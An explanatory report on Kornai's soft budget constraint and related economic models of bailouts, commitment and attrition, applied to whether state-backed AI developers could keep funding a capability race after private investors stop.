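# Soft budget constraints and whether state-backed AI developers can outlast private rivals

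## What a soft budget constraint is

A firm has a soft budget constraint when it can expect a supporter, usually the state, to cover losses that would otherwise close it. The Hungarian economist János Kornai writes in *The Soft Budget Constraint* (2014) that he first expressed the idea in 1976. He had been studying state-owned firms in socialist Hungary, but economists have since applied the concept to banks, hospitals, local governments and the branches of multinational companies. It also bears on whether government-backed developers of artificial intelligence (AI) could keep building ever more expensive models at a loss after private investors had stopped paying.

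### Hungary after 1968

On 1 January 1968 the Hungarian government stopped giving state-owned firms compulsory production plans. Firms were now supposed to trade with one another largely through markets and aim for profit. Workers received a share of the profit, and profitable firms could also pay higher wages. *The Dilemmas of a Socialist Economy* (Kornai, 1979), a published lecture, describes what followed. In the first ten years of the reform, the state did not fully liquidate a single loss-making firm, and no firm went bankrupt, even though world market prices rose sharply and Hungary's terms of trade worsened. Hungarians said that the state budget "took over" the losses. Firms could not keep most of their profits either, since the state taxed away and redistributed almost two-thirds of their gross profit.

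Kornai attributed this to officials' sense of fairness rather than foolishness. He imagined two firms, G and H, whose employees work equally well. H has older machinery, or the price office has fixed a lower margin on its products, or the world price of its exports has fallen. Its workers therefore earn less than G's for the same work. They consider this unjust, and officials raised on the principle of equal pay for equal work tend to agree. Bad luck and bad management produce the same deficit, so help meant for unlucky firms also reaches badly run ones.

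Officials also had their own motive for rescuing firms. Only about a quarter of investment in Hungary was fully decentralised. Central authorities decided the rest, either alone or jointly with the bank and the firm. When a new plant cost more than planned, or its exports would not sell at the expected price, everyone who had approved it had an interest in a rescue, which let them avoid the question of who was responsible.

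Managers learned from this that a firm in difficulty could send delegates to the ministries to lobby for subsidies, tax allowances and easy credit, instead of changing its products and cutting its costs, which was painful and might fail. Many firms chose to lobby, and so returned almost voluntarily to the patronage that the reform had freed them from. They also invested carelessly, because neither their survival nor their growth depended strictly on profit.

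### The firm and its supporter

In textbook economics, a budget constraint means that a household cannot plan to spend more than it expects to have. Vahabi (2001), in *The Soft Budget Constraint*, explains that Kornai turned this assumption about rational planning into an empirical question. Whether a firm's revenue actually limits its spending depends on the institutions around it.

*Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) gives the standard definition, which involves two organisations: a firm, or other body meant to live within its income, and a supporting organisation, such as a ministry, state bank, fund or parent company. The firm has a hard budget constraint if nobody will cover a lasting deficit, so that it must shrink or close. The constraint is soft if the firm can expect a supporting organisation to pay all or part of the deficit. The state does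 not have to own the firm or be the supporting organisation.

Maskin and Xu (2001), in *Soft Budget Constraint Theories*, single out two features of the relationship that Kornai described. The supporter has close administrative ties to the firm, and when the firm overspends its agreed budget, the supporter renegotiates the budget to cover the overspending. Most economists who model this treat it as a commitment problem, in which the supporter cannot credibly promise not to pay later, when paying will look cheaper than closing the firm.

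Vahabi argues that Kornai contradicts himself by describing soft budgets from observation but basing the hard budget on the ideal firm of a perfectly competitive market. Kornai then measured the waste of real socialist firms against that ideal. If Vahabi is right, a state-owned firm should be compared with private firms as they actually behave, including how patient their investors are.

### Expectation and degree

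A firm has a soft budget constraint when the people who make its decisions expect a rescue if it gets into trouble. Kornai (2009), in *The Soft Budget Constraint Syndrome in the Hospital Sector*, rejected applying the term to every government bailout. If managers plan on the assumption that failure means closure, and the government then unexpectedly steps in, their constraint was still hard when they made those plans. Managers who wrongly count on help have a soft constraint even if the help never arrives, because they have already spent as if it would.

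An organisation usually expects rescue because it has seen rescues before. In 1996 the Hungarian state paid 4 billion forints to relieve 38 indebted hospitals. The number of hospitals in financial trouble fell and then rose again, and in 2002 a second programme rescued 30 hospitals, 16 of which had been in the first. Kornai concluded that the hospitals had planned on another bailout. But an organisation can also expect rescue without any precedent, for instance because it is a monopoly that provides an essential service, or because its directors have friends who control the money.

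Softness is also a matter of degree. Kornai (1986), in an earlier article called *The Soft Budget Constraint*, tied it to a probability: the more likely the firm thinks it is that somebody else will pay for its excess spending, the softer its constraint. The probability can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and an invented example shows how it changes decisions. A project costs 100. It has an even chance of returning 160, for a profit of 60, and an even chance of returning nothing. If the managers believe that a supporter would cover the loss with probability *q*, the firm's expected gain is

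0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × (1 − *q*) × 100 = 50*q* − 20.

If there is no chance of rescue (*q* = 0), the firm expects to lose 20 and declines the project. Once *q* passes 0.4, the firm goes ahead because the supporter bears enough of the expected loss to make the project profitable for the firm on average. The firm and supporter together still expect to lose 20. At *q* = 1, the firm expects to gain 30 and the supporter to lose 50. Nobody can observe *q* directly, so economists have to infer it from the record of losses and rescues.

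### How supporters pay

A rescue here means any support that keeps a loss-making firm in business, and much of this support does not look like a bailout. Maskin and colleagues sort it into three types.

- **Fiscal means** draw on the state budget. Hungarian ministries, for example, exempted struggling firms from tax.
- **Credit** comes from a bank that lends on terms no ordinary lender would offer, or that lets a firm postpone repayment. If the bank postpones repayment for ever, the loan has become a subsidy.
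- **Indirect protection** raises the firm's income at someone else's expense. A barrier to steel imports, for example, lets a loss-making domestic steelworks charge its customers more, and no payment appears in the state's accounts.

Hungary's price office helped firms in trouble indirectly, by granting them price increases out of turn. A state can also buy new shares in a firm when private investors would not. Support may even come from people or firms that did not agree to give it. Vahabi, drawing on Kornai's later work, lists unpaid bills between firms and unpaid wages among the channels that kept firms going after socialism. Suppliers and employees were in effect lending money to their customers and employers.

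Abolishing subsidies does not necessarily harden a firm's budget constraint. In several post-socialist countries, the banks took over from the treasury in financing state-owned firms, and the firms' budget constraints stayed soft.

### Three reasons a firm can go on losing money

Loss tolerance is the willingness to keep funding losses, and a soft budget constraint is only one source of it. The sources are hard to tell apart from outside because in each case the accounts show a deficit every year and money coming in to cover it. Schaffer's *Do Firms in Transition Economies have Soft Budget Constraints?* discusses this difficulty for the formerly socialist countries, where economists had been inferring soft budget constraints from data on losses, subsidies and financing. Some of the apparent evidence was ordinary business practice, such as overdue trade credit, which firms there had no more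 of than firms in the West.

A company with large reserves, or with a rich and patient owner who has agreed to spend a certain sum, can lose money for years without anyone rescuing it. Its budget constraint is still hard, because when the money runs out and nobody replaces it, the company has to shrink or close.

A government may support a national AI developer for its strategic value, meaning benefits beyond the developer's profits, such as independence from foreign suppliers or an advantage in defence. If the government knows roughly what the losses will be and thinks the strategic value is worth more, its support is a purchase rather than a soft budget constraint. An army also earns nothing, but people don't call its budget soft for that reason. This kind of support should last as long as the government values the benefits that highly, and it could end quickly if an ally offered the same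 benefits for less money.

Under a soft budget constraint, a supporter keeps funding a project it would have turned down had it known the full cost at the start. It pays because the early money is gone and closing the firm looks worse than carrying on.

The last two differ in what the supporter would have chosen before it had spent anything. That choice is hypothetical, so an observer has to look for signs of it, and the best one available is probably the renegotiation that Maskin and Xu stress. A planned purchase has its price in the original budget, whereas a soft constraint leads to a series of revisions. This sign can mislead, because officials sometimes deliberately give a low figure to get a project approved, and a minister defending an overrun can nearly always find a strategic reason for it afterwards.

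A government purchase can also become a soft budget constraint. *Policy burden, privatization and soft budget constraint*, a theoretical paper, examines firms that governments require to carry out policy tasks. In its model, these burdens lead managers to work less hard, which makes the firm less efficient and leaves the government to cover losses afterwards. Selling the firm does not help if the burden remains, because a private owner will demand more in subsidies than a state-owned firm would in the same position. The argument also applies to a private AI company that takes on a national task. A government that cannot do without the result will find it hard to refuse when the company asks for more money.

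### Why soft budgets lead to shortage

Kornai's larger claim concerned whole economies. In a 1979 article in *Econometrica*, he contrasted demand-constrained systems, typical of capitalism, with resource-constrained systems, typical of socialism. In a demand-constrained system, a firm could produce more with the workers and machines it has, but it cannot find enough buyers at a price that covers its costs, so there are usually unsold goods and idle capacity. In a resource-constrained system, buyers take whatever the firm makes, and production stops when any necessary input runs out, such as steel, labour or a particular spare part.

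A firm that has to live on its revenue stops buying an input once another unit costs more than it brings in. When a firm has a soft budget constraint, somebody else will cover its losses, so higher prices do little to restrain its demand for materials, workers and investment. When most firms in a country behave this way, their combined demand exceeds supply. Firms then hoard inputs in case they cannot get them later, which makes the shortage worse. Hungary had this kind of labour shortage by the late 1970s. Kornai told his Dublin audience that a manager would hesitate to dismiss a careless worker because a replacement might be impossible to find.

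The economist Stanislaw Gomulka disputed in 1985 that soft budgets cause shortages, arguing that high enough prices would abolish shortages of consumer goods whatever the state of firms' budgets. Kornai himself claimed in 1986 only that soft budgets may produce excess demand under certain conditions. Soft budgets seem to cause shortages only if many buyers have them and prices do not rise far enough to ration the supply. If a few state-backed AI developers with soft budgets were buying chips and electricity in a mostly private market, the more likely result would be higher prices, which their rivals would also have to pay.

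### State-backed AI developers

Companies that build the most advanced AI models are in a capability race, spending to build the most capable models first, even at a loss. Much of this is capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets, mostly data centres and chips. Private investors may at some point stop funding the losses. Would state-backed developers then carry on, and would that be enough to put them ahead?

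In this report, an AI developer is state-backed if a government owns, partly owns or regularly finances it. This includes a government laboratory that trains its own models and a company in which a state investment fund holds shares. It also includes a privately owned company that relies year after year on loans from state banks or on computing power that the state pays for. A company that sells its models to ministries at the ordinary price does not count, nor does one that once received a research grant. A private laboratory whose rich parent company covers its losses is not state-backed either, although its budget constraint may well be soft. Partial ownership is harder to interpret, because a small stake that a state fund bought for the return meets the definition but is little evidence of what the government would do if the company ran out of money.

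A developer has a soft budget constraint if its managers expect to be rescued from financial trouble. State backing consists of ownership and payments, so a developer can have state backing without a soft budget constraint, or the reverse. Kornai followed 42 publicly financed Hungarian hospitals that were in financial trouble in mid-2002. None had closed by the end of 2006, but the authorities shut or merged five of them in 2007. A private AI company that has never taken public money may still plan on a rescue if its managers believe that no government would let it fail.

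## Why a government keeps funding a project it would not have started

Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, developed what has become the standard model of the commitment problem. Economists had mostly attributed soft budget constraints to politics, such as a government's fear of unemployment. They accepted that politics matters, but in their model a bank that seeks only profit can have the same problem. They treated soft budget constraints as the normal case and asked how any lender manages to impose a hard one.

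### Two instalments

In the model, managers with no money of their own ask a bank to fund a project. A good project needs one instalment and a poor project needs two. The managers know which kind they have, but the bank finds out only after paying the first instalment, when a poor project is still unfinished. The bank then either liquidates the project and recovers what it can, or refinances it with a second instalment. In their 2003 survey, Kornai, Maskin and Roland replace the bank with a general supporting organisation, so that the model also covers a government that cares about more than money.

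Managers also benefit from finishing a project, even one that loses money for everyone else, because it brings them perks, experience and a better reputation. If the government closes the project halfway, the managers' work is wasted and they have a failure on their record.

Suppose each instalment of a project costs $10 billion. A poor project, if finished, returns $8 billion in money and provides benefits worth $3 billion to its managers and another $3 billion to the wider economy, perhaps through staff who take their skills to other firms. Liquidating it after the first instalment recovers $3 billion but leaves its managers the equivalent of $1 billion worse off. The government counts all these gains and losses, while a private investor counts only the money.

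| Billions of dollars | Government | Investor who counts only money |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the finished project | 8 + 3 + 3 = 14 | 8 |
| Refinancing, after paying the second 10 | 4 | −2 |
| Liquidation | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 |
| Whole project, after paying both instalments | −6 | −12 |

The government refinances because continuing would return 4, net of the new spending, while liquidating would return only 2. It is right to ignore the first 10, which is gone either way, so it is not committing the sunk-cost fallacy of carrying on because it has already spent so much. But it would have refused the project at the start if it had known that it would spend 20 to get 14. The investor liquidates because continuing would lose 2, while liquidating would return 3.

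The same reasoning works with other numbers. Let *V* be the value of the finished project and *L* the value of liquidating it, both as the supporter counts them. The supporter refinances if *V* − 10 is more than *L*, and it would have refused the project at the start if *V* was less than 20. Both are true when

10 + *L* < *V* < 20.

For the government this range runs from 12 to 20, and the project's value of 14 falls inside it. For the investor the range runs from 13 to 20, and the project's value of 8 falls below it. The width of the range is 10 − *L*, the part of the first instalment that liquidation does not recover, so the softness comes from spending that nobody can get back. Counting wider benefits makes a government finish more projects than an investor would, but it also makes the government willing to start more of them, so it does not widen the range. If the benefit to the wider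 economy were 10 instead of 3, the finished project would be worth 21, and the government would have chosen to fund it knowing the full cost.

Managers with a poor project have to decide whether to apply in the first place. If they expect a rescue with probability *q*, they expect to gain

3*q* − (1 − *q*) = 4*q* − 1,

which is positive once *q* passes one in four. A government that closed seven poor projects out of ten would still attract them. In the example they can do better than guess, because they can work out that the government will prefer to refinance.

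The government pays the first instalment because some applicants have good projects. Suppose a good project costs 10 and is worth 16, a gain of 6. Each poor project loses 6, so the programme makes a net gain only if more than half of the projects are good.

### Why a promise not to pay fails

Suppose the government announces at the start that it will never pay a second instalment. When a poor project runs out of money, finishing it is still worth 4 and closing it is still worth 2, so managers who know this apply anyway. If they believed the threat, managers of poor projects would not apply, and the government would never have to carry it out.

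Writing the promise into a contract does not help in the model, because both sides want to cancel the contract when the promise has to be kept. Threatening the managers personally may not work either. Dewatripont and Maskin point out that a threat to jail them is not very credible if they are needed to finish the project. This seems a serious obstacle wherever a project depends on a few specialists.

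A promise works only if it changes what the government gains or loses when it decides. In the example, the government would have to lose more than 2 by breaking the promise, for instance through a court case or a lost election. Guo (2025), in *Two-Instrument Screening under Soft Budget Constraints*, derives a related condition for a province that gives its municipalities grants in advance and can rescue them later. Never rescuing any of them is the province's best policy only if its loss from the first dollar of rescue is large enough. If that loss starts small and then climbs steeply with each further dollar, the province makes smaller rescues but still makes them. By the same logic, a government that could never get a huge bailout through parliament might still extend a loan or postpone a tax bill.

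A government could also try to deter poor projects by building a reputation for closing them. Maskin (1996), in *Theories of the soft budget-constraint*, acknowledged that this might work, and that the models assume it fails without explaining why. In the example, that assumption is doubtful if the government has many applicants. The government loses 2 by closing a poor project but saves 6 for each one that stays away as a result, so it should be keen to close one to deter others. But a government with a single national champion has few future applicants to deter, so the reputation is worth much less to it.

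### Why dispersed lenders find it easier to stop

Dewatripont and Maskin's remedy is to spread the money among several lenders. In their simplest version, two banks each have enough for one instalment. The first bank pays its instalment and supervises the project, and this supervision raises the chance that a poor project will eventually return something. The managers then have to ask the second bank for the rest, which cannot see how carefully the first bank has supervised.

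Another invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that a finished poor project pays either 20 or nothing, and that liquidation recovers nothing. The chance of getting 20 is 75% if the first bank supervises closely, which costs it 3, and 45% if it does not. A single bank with plenty of money supervises and refinances, since

0.75 × 20 − 3 − 10 = 2,

which is better than the zero it would get from liquidation. It has still lost 8 on the whole project.

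With two banks, the second needs a claim on 13.3 of the 20 to get its 10 back on average, even if it expects the first bank to supervise. That leaves 6.7 for the first bank. Close supervision raises the chance of receiving this 6.7 by 30 percentage points, which is worth 2, but it costs 3, so the first bank does not supervise. The second bank can foresee this and refuses to lend 10, because an unsupervised project returns only 9 on average. The project then closes. Managers with poor projects can foresee the closure, so they do not apply.

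The banks thus benefit from being worse at looking after a failing project. Having several lenders also makes refinancing harder because they all have to agree to new terms, and a bank that could afford the second instalment may not want so much of its capital in one project. Dewatripont and Maskin also let investors choose how large a bank to form. When small banks can refuse to refinance and large ones cannot, the poor projects go to the large banks, and the small banks drive the large ones out of business.

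Whether a lender refinances a project depends on how much money it still has free, rather than on its size. A large bank that has lent out all its money is in nearly the same position as a small one. Dewatripont and Maskin suggest that the central authorities of socialist economies were too liquid, and therefore soft, because they could print money to refinance projects.

A private financier also becomes soft if it has enough free money and would lose less by finishing a poor project than by abandoning it. If the poor project in the first example returned 15 in money instead of 8, the investor would finish it, because spending another 10 would leave a net 5, compared with 3 from stopping. The investor would then have spent 20 in total to get 15. A private AI company with one very rich parent is closer to this case than to the case of two banks. Spreading the money among small banks does not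 always prevent refinancing. If a poor project returns enough even with careless supervision, small banks refinance it too, and large banks have the advantage because they supervise better.

It also matters who controls the decision. Maskin describes work by the economist David Li, who supposed that the managers share control, so that refinancing goes ahead if either they or the investor want it. In the first example, the managers would want at least 4 to accept closure, since they would give up 3 and lose 1. The investor is 5 better off liquidating, so it can afford to pay them. If finishing the project were worth 5 to the managers, they would want 6, and letting them finish would be cheaper for the investor. An investor who would otherwise close a project may therefore keep funding it when the managers can block closure.

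Ending a project early under a hard budget constraint saves money only if the project is poor. Some projects need two instalments and then earn far more than both, but after the first, outsiders cannot tell them from poor ones. If all the lenders are small and suspicious, capable managers expect no second instalment and choose quick projects with modest returns. If the lenders are large and willing to provide a second instalment, capable managers can take on slow projects, whose profits may cover the losses on poor ones. Dewatripont and Maskin show that either arrangement can persist in the same economy, and they loosely associate the first with American and British finance and the second with German and Japanese banks. When slow projects pay well enough and most managers are capable, everybody is better off with the second arrangement.

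### Why supporters want to rescue

In the model, a supporter rescues a project because finishing it is worth more to the supporter than closing it. That worth depends on what the supporter cares about. The Hungarian officials, for example, sympathized with unlucky firms partly out of paternalism, a feeling that the state is responsible for its firms much as a parent is for a child.

Governments also worry about spillovers, the effects of a closure on suppliers, customers and lenders, and a firm can exploit this worry. Maskin restates a model by Ilya Segal in which a monopolist can cut its costs but may choose not to. If it modernises, it earns 1. If it does not, it loses 2, but the public values its output enough that the government would pay up to 8 to keep it open. If the two sides settle on a subsidy of 4, the monopolist ends up with 2, more than it would have earned by modernising. This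 strategy fails when many firms compete, because a firm that neglects to modernise cannot count on a subsidy when others can serve its customers.

The people who make the decision may also have personal motives. An official may want to protect their reputation, a politician may want jobs for supporters, and either may want a bribe. These motives can lead them to rescue a firm even when closing it would be better for the state at that point.

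### Officials who gamble on recovery

In *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism*, Guriev (2017) explains why officials keep failing firms alive in economies where the state owns major companies but does not set prices. An official oversees a state-owned firm on behalf of a politician who wants it to do well. The politician cannot observe the firm closely, so he rewards the official if it succeeds and punishes him if it fails. When an investment he approved fails, the official learns that the firm is probably badly run. Closing or selling it would serve the public best, but it would also show the politician that the official had done his job badly.

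Suppose another 10 billion dollars would give the firm a 20% chance of being worth 25 billion. On average, the state would get back 5 billion for its 10. But the official gets no bonus if he closes the firm and has a 20% chance of one if he keeps it going, so he asks for the money, describing it as an investment. Guriev calls this gambling for resurrection. The politician knows the official may take this gamble but offers the bonus anyway, because without it the official would have little reason to work hard.

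In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, the funder knows everything by the time it refinances, and refinancing is then its best choice. In Guriev's account, the state would do better to stop, but the money continues because the person who knows this has a reason to hide it. Better reporting and independent boards could therefore prevent some rescues. Guriev also recommends outlawing preferential support for state-owned firms, as the European Union does in its state aid rules. He expects officials to try to get around such a law, but thinks stricter rules would make bailouts more expensive and so rarer.

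Guriev argues that a private creditor has a stronger reason to pursue a failing borrower because its own capital is not free. It does, but private lenders also have employees who dislike admitting losses. Guriev compares his mechanism with Japan's "zombie" firms, which stayed alive because banks, under pressure from supervisors and unwilling to report losses, rolled over their loans instead of writing them off. These banks were not necessarily state-owned, although they could expect a bailout themselves.

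The rescues also harm private competitors, because managers who expect a bailout bid up the price of capital and labour. Guriev calls this a "bailout tax". Failing private firms have to close, while failing state-owned firms get a second chance and can expand. The surviving state-owned firms may therefore be larger and more profitable than the surviving private ones, even though they are worse run on average. Their profits are weak evidence of good management unless one also counts the public money that kept them open.

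### Politicians who know what they are paying for

In *Politicians and Firms*, Shleifer and Vishny argue that politicians often support firms they know are inefficient, and reject the idea that this support comes from finding out too late. British governments knew which coal mines were the worst, and Shleifer and Vishny say the Labour party kept them open largely to hold the support of unionised miners. Air France had far too many employees, and some Italian state steel plants had a payroll but never produced anything.

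In their model, a politician wants a firm to employ people it does not need, and the firm's manager wants money. Suppose 1,000 surplus workers would cost the firm $50 million a year in wages. The jobs are worth $40 million to the politician in votes and support, so he would not pay for them with his own money. But he can offer the firm a $55 million subsidy from the treasury. The resulting quarrels with the finance ministry and complaints from taxpayers are only as bad for him as losing $20 million. The firm gains $5 million, the politician gains the equivalent of $20 million, and the taxpayers lose $55 million. The arrangement can continue as long as the jobs remain worth the political trouble.

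Nobody in this example has made a mistake, and nobody wishes he could have committed in advance to refusing a rescue. Maskin notes that a closely related model by Shleifer, Vishny and Maxim Boycko has no sequence of decisions over time, so the commitment problem does not arise. The rescue would end if subsidies became politically damaging or the workers' votes stopped mattering, but learning more about the firm would not end it.

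A manager can also bribe the politician to ask for fewer surplus workers, or give him a share of the subsidy. Shleifer and Vishny find that if bribery is unrestricted, the number of surplus jobs and the size of the subsidy are the same whether the state or private shareholders own the firm. The manager and the politician take money from the treasury until the political cost of another dollar reaches a dollar, and divide the proceeds. In the extreme case of a dictator who needs no votes, the surplus jobs disappear but the kickbacks remain.

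Shleifer and Vishny also consider what voters will tolerate. A government that openly subsidised a very profitable company would cause a scandal, because the money would go to rich shareholders, but it can defend subsidising a company that is losing money as a way to save jobs. Profitable firms are therefore the most likely to reform after privatisation, since they can't count on the government subsidising them to stay as they are.

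Shleifer and Vishny's theory fits old industries such as coal, where everybody could compare one mine with another. They acknowledge that it fits research and development less well, because a government may plausibly be badly informed about new and uncertain projects. Dewatripont and Maskin's account therefore seems the better guide to the early stages of a project to build a new kind of AI model. Shleifer and Vishny's account becomes more plausible once the developer has thousands of employees and data centres in particular constituencies.

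Robinson and Torvik (2009), in *A political economy theory of the soft budget constraint*, combine the two. They keep the two instalments but let politicians know from the start that a project is bad. A politician would like to promise that his supporters will get money after an election, but they have no reason to believe him. A half-finished project makes the promise believable. He will want to complete it because it is already under way and helps people he cares about, while his rival has less reason to do so. The supporters therefore need him to stay in power. A good project would not give them this reason to keep him, since any government would finish it.

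These politicians want the soft budget constraint, whereas the government in Dewatripont and Maskin's model would be glad to escape it. Their reactions to a law that makes rescues difficult may therefore help tell them apart. A government that cannot commit to refusing rescues should welcome the law, while one that uses rescues to win support should resist it or leave gaps in it.

Robinson and Torvik also find, somewhat to their surprise, that dictators who are less likely to lose power are more likely to use soft budgets in this way, because their supporters can be more confident that the next instalment will arrive. When power changes hands, the projects are at risk. Robinson and Torvik cite Keefer's 2002 study of the Dominican Republic, which reported that hundreds of projects begun under President Joaquín Balaguer had stopped under Leonel Fernández, and that Fernández's own unfinished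 projects stopped under his successor. A state-backed AI developer that one party had built up as its own could also be abandoned after an election, however much the state had already spent on it.

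## The case that state-backed AI developers could outlast private ones

A private AI developer can stay in a capability race only while investors expect it to be profitable. A government can keep its developer going for reasons other than profit, or because closing it has become too painful. Some analysts therefore expect state-backed developers to outlast private ones if the race becomes longer or more expensive than investors will accept. State-backed developers could do this without being better run, as long as someone kept funding them after their private rivals had given up.

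### Who has made the argument

Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025), a commentary from the London foreign-policy institute, makes this case most directly. It describes a possible collapse in which venture investors lose faith and American AI companies cut staff, raise prices and turn to military contracts. China would be "in a unique position to endure", because its developers draw on state investment and subsidies as well as private capital. They could then sell cheap models to the countries and industries that Western companies had abandoned, as Chinese firms had already done with mobile phones, solar power and electric vehicles. The commentary presents this as only one hypothetical future.

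In its commentary, Chatham House expected investors to lose faith partly because language models were reaching a plateau, with each increase in training costs producing less improvement. Models instead kept improving quickly throughout 2026. Chatham House's second reason was that hundreds of millions of people used chatbots but far fewer paid for them. Even if models keep improving, investors could still leave if developers cannot charge enough to cover their costs.

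Some of the endurance that Chatham House described comes from thrift. It says Chinese developers have favoured smaller, cheaper models and steady improvements. A company that spends little can survive a shortage of money without a rescue. Chatham House's *Low-cost Chinese AI models forge ahead, even in the US* (2025) cites estimates that Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, cost $4.6 million to train. It also reports that China subsidises electricity, cutting the bills of some of its largest data centres by up to half. Thrift may keep a developer in business, but it probably isn't enough to compete in building the most expensive models, which requires someone willing to cover large losses.

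Other writers have made parts of the same case. The Star's *China wants chips, US needs power* (2026) quotes analysts at the investment bank CICC as saying that state and private capital expect different returns and invest over different periods. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes Chinese AI as short of advanced chips but "backed by sustained state support". *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats continued American leadership as depending partly on resilient capital markets.

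A commentary summarised in Caixin Global's *America Risks an AI Bubble While China Risks Falling Behind* (2026) gives an economic reason for the state to fund AI. Much of AI's benefit goes to people other than its investors, so private investors normally spend too little on it. In the United States, a stock market bubble is making up the difference, at the risk of a crash. China has no comparable boom, so it must use state-backed finance and bank credit. The commentary's premise is that the Chinese government is investing too little, so its advice is weaker evidence that the government will pay.

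ORF Middle East's *The Geopolitical Implications of the Looming AI Bubble* recommends sustaining a bubble until the economy regains its balance, and says China did this in the 2000s. This requires a lot of extra capital, which a government that controls large banks can presumably find more easily than nervous shareholders can.

### How long each side should keep paying

A hypothetical race shows how a government and a group of investors could make different choices given the same facts. Staying in the race costs $20 billion a year. Each year brings a 10% chance of a breakthrough that would end the race and be worth $150 billion to investors. Another year is therefore worth $15 billion to them on average, less than it costs, so they stop. Waiting would not help, because the odds and cost will be the same next year. The race would last ten years on average, so investors who stayed to the end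 would expect to spend $200 billion to win $150 billion.

Now suppose a government counts the same 150 and adds 100 of strategic value, perhaps because it would no longer depend on foreign models. Another year is worth 25 to the government, so it carries on. It expects to spend 200 to win 250. This is a planned purchase, so the developer's budget constraint can still be hard.

If the yearly cost rises to 40, the government should stop too, because it would be paying 15 more than it could expect to gain. It would never have entered the race at this price. But now that the developer exists, closing it may be costly, because state banks would have to write off their loans and ministers would have to explain the failure. If closure would cost the government 20 this year, covering the gap of 15 looks cheaper, and the developer therefore has a soft budget constraint.

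| Yearly cost of the race | Investors | Government that can close the developer freely | Government that would lose 20 by closing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | pay | pay | pay |
| 20 | stop | pay | pay |
| 40 | stop | stop | pay |
| 60 | stop | stop | stop |

The government in the last column faces the same choice again a year later. If it keeps paying until the breakthrough arrives, it will lose 150 on average to avoid a closure that would have cost 20. A minister who expects to have left office by then may still prefer to pay. But even this government stops paying once the race costs more than 45 a year, the 25 it expects to gain plus the 20 it would lose by closing the developer.

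How much longer a state-backed developer lasts depends on how fast costs rise. Suppose they double every year while the prize and the odds stay the same. They would pass the investors' limit of 15, reach the government's ordinary limit of 25 about nine months later, and reach 45 about ten months after that. Strategic value and softness together would keep the developer in the race roughly a year and a half longer. If costs levelled off at 20 or 40, it could stay in until it won. The outlasting argument is therefore much more persuasive for a long race at a steady cost than for one in which each generation of models costs far more than the last.

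The reason the investors stopped also matters. If progress slowed and the yearly chance of a breakthrough fell to 5%, another year would be worth 7.5 to investors and 12.5 to the government. Both are below 20, so a government that could close its developer freely would stop too. A plateau of the kind Chatham House expected would therefore have weakened the state's reasons for continuing as well as the investors'. The state has a clearer advantage when the technology works but private companies cannot capture enough of the benefit.

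### Contests of endurance

A developer with a rival also has to consider how long the rival will stay. Economists call this a war of attrition. *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* traces the idea to the biologist John Maynard Smith, who introduced it in 1974 to study conflicts between animals. Each of two players chooses when to give up if the other has not already done so. A player does worse by giving up late than by giving up early, but does better if the other gives up first.

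Firms can therefore have a good commercial reason to stay open at a loss. Takahashi (2011), in *Estimating a War of Attrition*, studied American cinemas between 1949 and 1955, when television was taking away their audiences. In his estimated model, cinemas losing money stayed open if they expected to outlast their competitors. An AI developer that loses money for years may be making the same calculation, without expecting a rescue.

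*A Theory of Exit in Duopoly* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1986) models two firms that each know their own costs but not their rival's. A high-cost firm would tend to leave early, so the longer a rival stays, the more likely it is to have low costs, and each firm grows more pessimistic as it waits. State backing adds uncertainty about how long the government will pay. A private developer that watches a state-backed rival survive a bad year may not know whether the rival is efficient or subsidised, but either way it has reason to expect the rival to be there next year.

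Suppose two developers each lose 10 a year while both remain, and the one left at the end gains 40. A private developer should stay another year if it thinks its rival has more than a one-in-four chance of leaving during that year. If it is convinced that the state will never let the rival close, it should leave at once. State backing then shortens the contest, and the government wins cheaply because its reputation for paying has made most of the payments unnecessary.

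The contest lasts longer if both developers expect a rescue. If each expects its government to cover 80% of its annual loss of 10, each bears only 2 a year and will stay for a 5% chance that the other leaves that year. If both expect full cover, neither has a financial reason to leave. Together they lose 20 a year, so after two years their losses equal what the winner stands to gain. This can happen even when only one developer is state-backed, because a private company may also expect a rescue.

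In a war of attrition, a firm wins by outlasting its rivals, as when a cinema gains its competitor's customers by being the last one open, but the prize in a capability race may go to whoever finishes first. A state-backed developer could therefore survive every private rival and still lose, if one of them made the breakthrough before running out of money.

### Cutting off a rival's investors

Besides waiting for its rivals to leave the market, a state-backed developer could try to drive them out by selling its models so cheaply that they lose money. *Predatory Pricing*, a study of American competition law, says that economists no longer accept the simple "deep pockets" theory of this tactic, in which a rich firm can bear the losses for longer than a poor one, except in certain regulatory cases. If the poorer firm has a profitable future, investors should be willing to finance it through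 the price war.

Bolton and Scharfstein (1990), in *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting*, explain why investors might refuse to keep funding a firm. Investors cannot see everything managers do with their money, so they protect themselves by threatening to end funding if the firm performs badly. This gives a competitor a reason to make the firm perform badly.

Suppose investors will give a developer a second instalment of funding only if it reaches a sales target, which it has an 80% chance of doing. A rival could give away a similar model, which would cost the rival 3 and reduce the developer's chance to 40%. If driving the developer out is worth 10 to the rival, raising the chance of that by 40 percentage points is worth 4, so the rival gains more than the giveaway costs.

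The investors could respond by promising to pay the second instalment half the time even when the developer misses its target. The giveaway would then raise the chance of closure by only 20 percentage points, which is worth 2 to the rival. Since the giveaway costs 3, the rival has no reason to try it. But the managers would also have less to fear from missing the target through laziness. Bolton and Scharfstein find that the best contract balances these two dangers.

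*Predatory Pricing* explains why investors who want to excuse only the losses that a predator caused usually can't. An outsider may be unable to tell whether a price war or bad management caused the losses, since the firm's managers can manipulate its accounts, and proving the cause in court is slow and uncertain. This is hardest with new companies, which often lose money at first anyway.

In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, the threat to stop funding deters poor projects, but Bolton and Scharfstein show that competitors can exploit this threat to harm a good firm. A state-backed developer is safe from this kind of attack if its government will pay regardless of its sales. In this respect, a soft budget constraint is an advantage, whatever its effect on the developer's efficiency.

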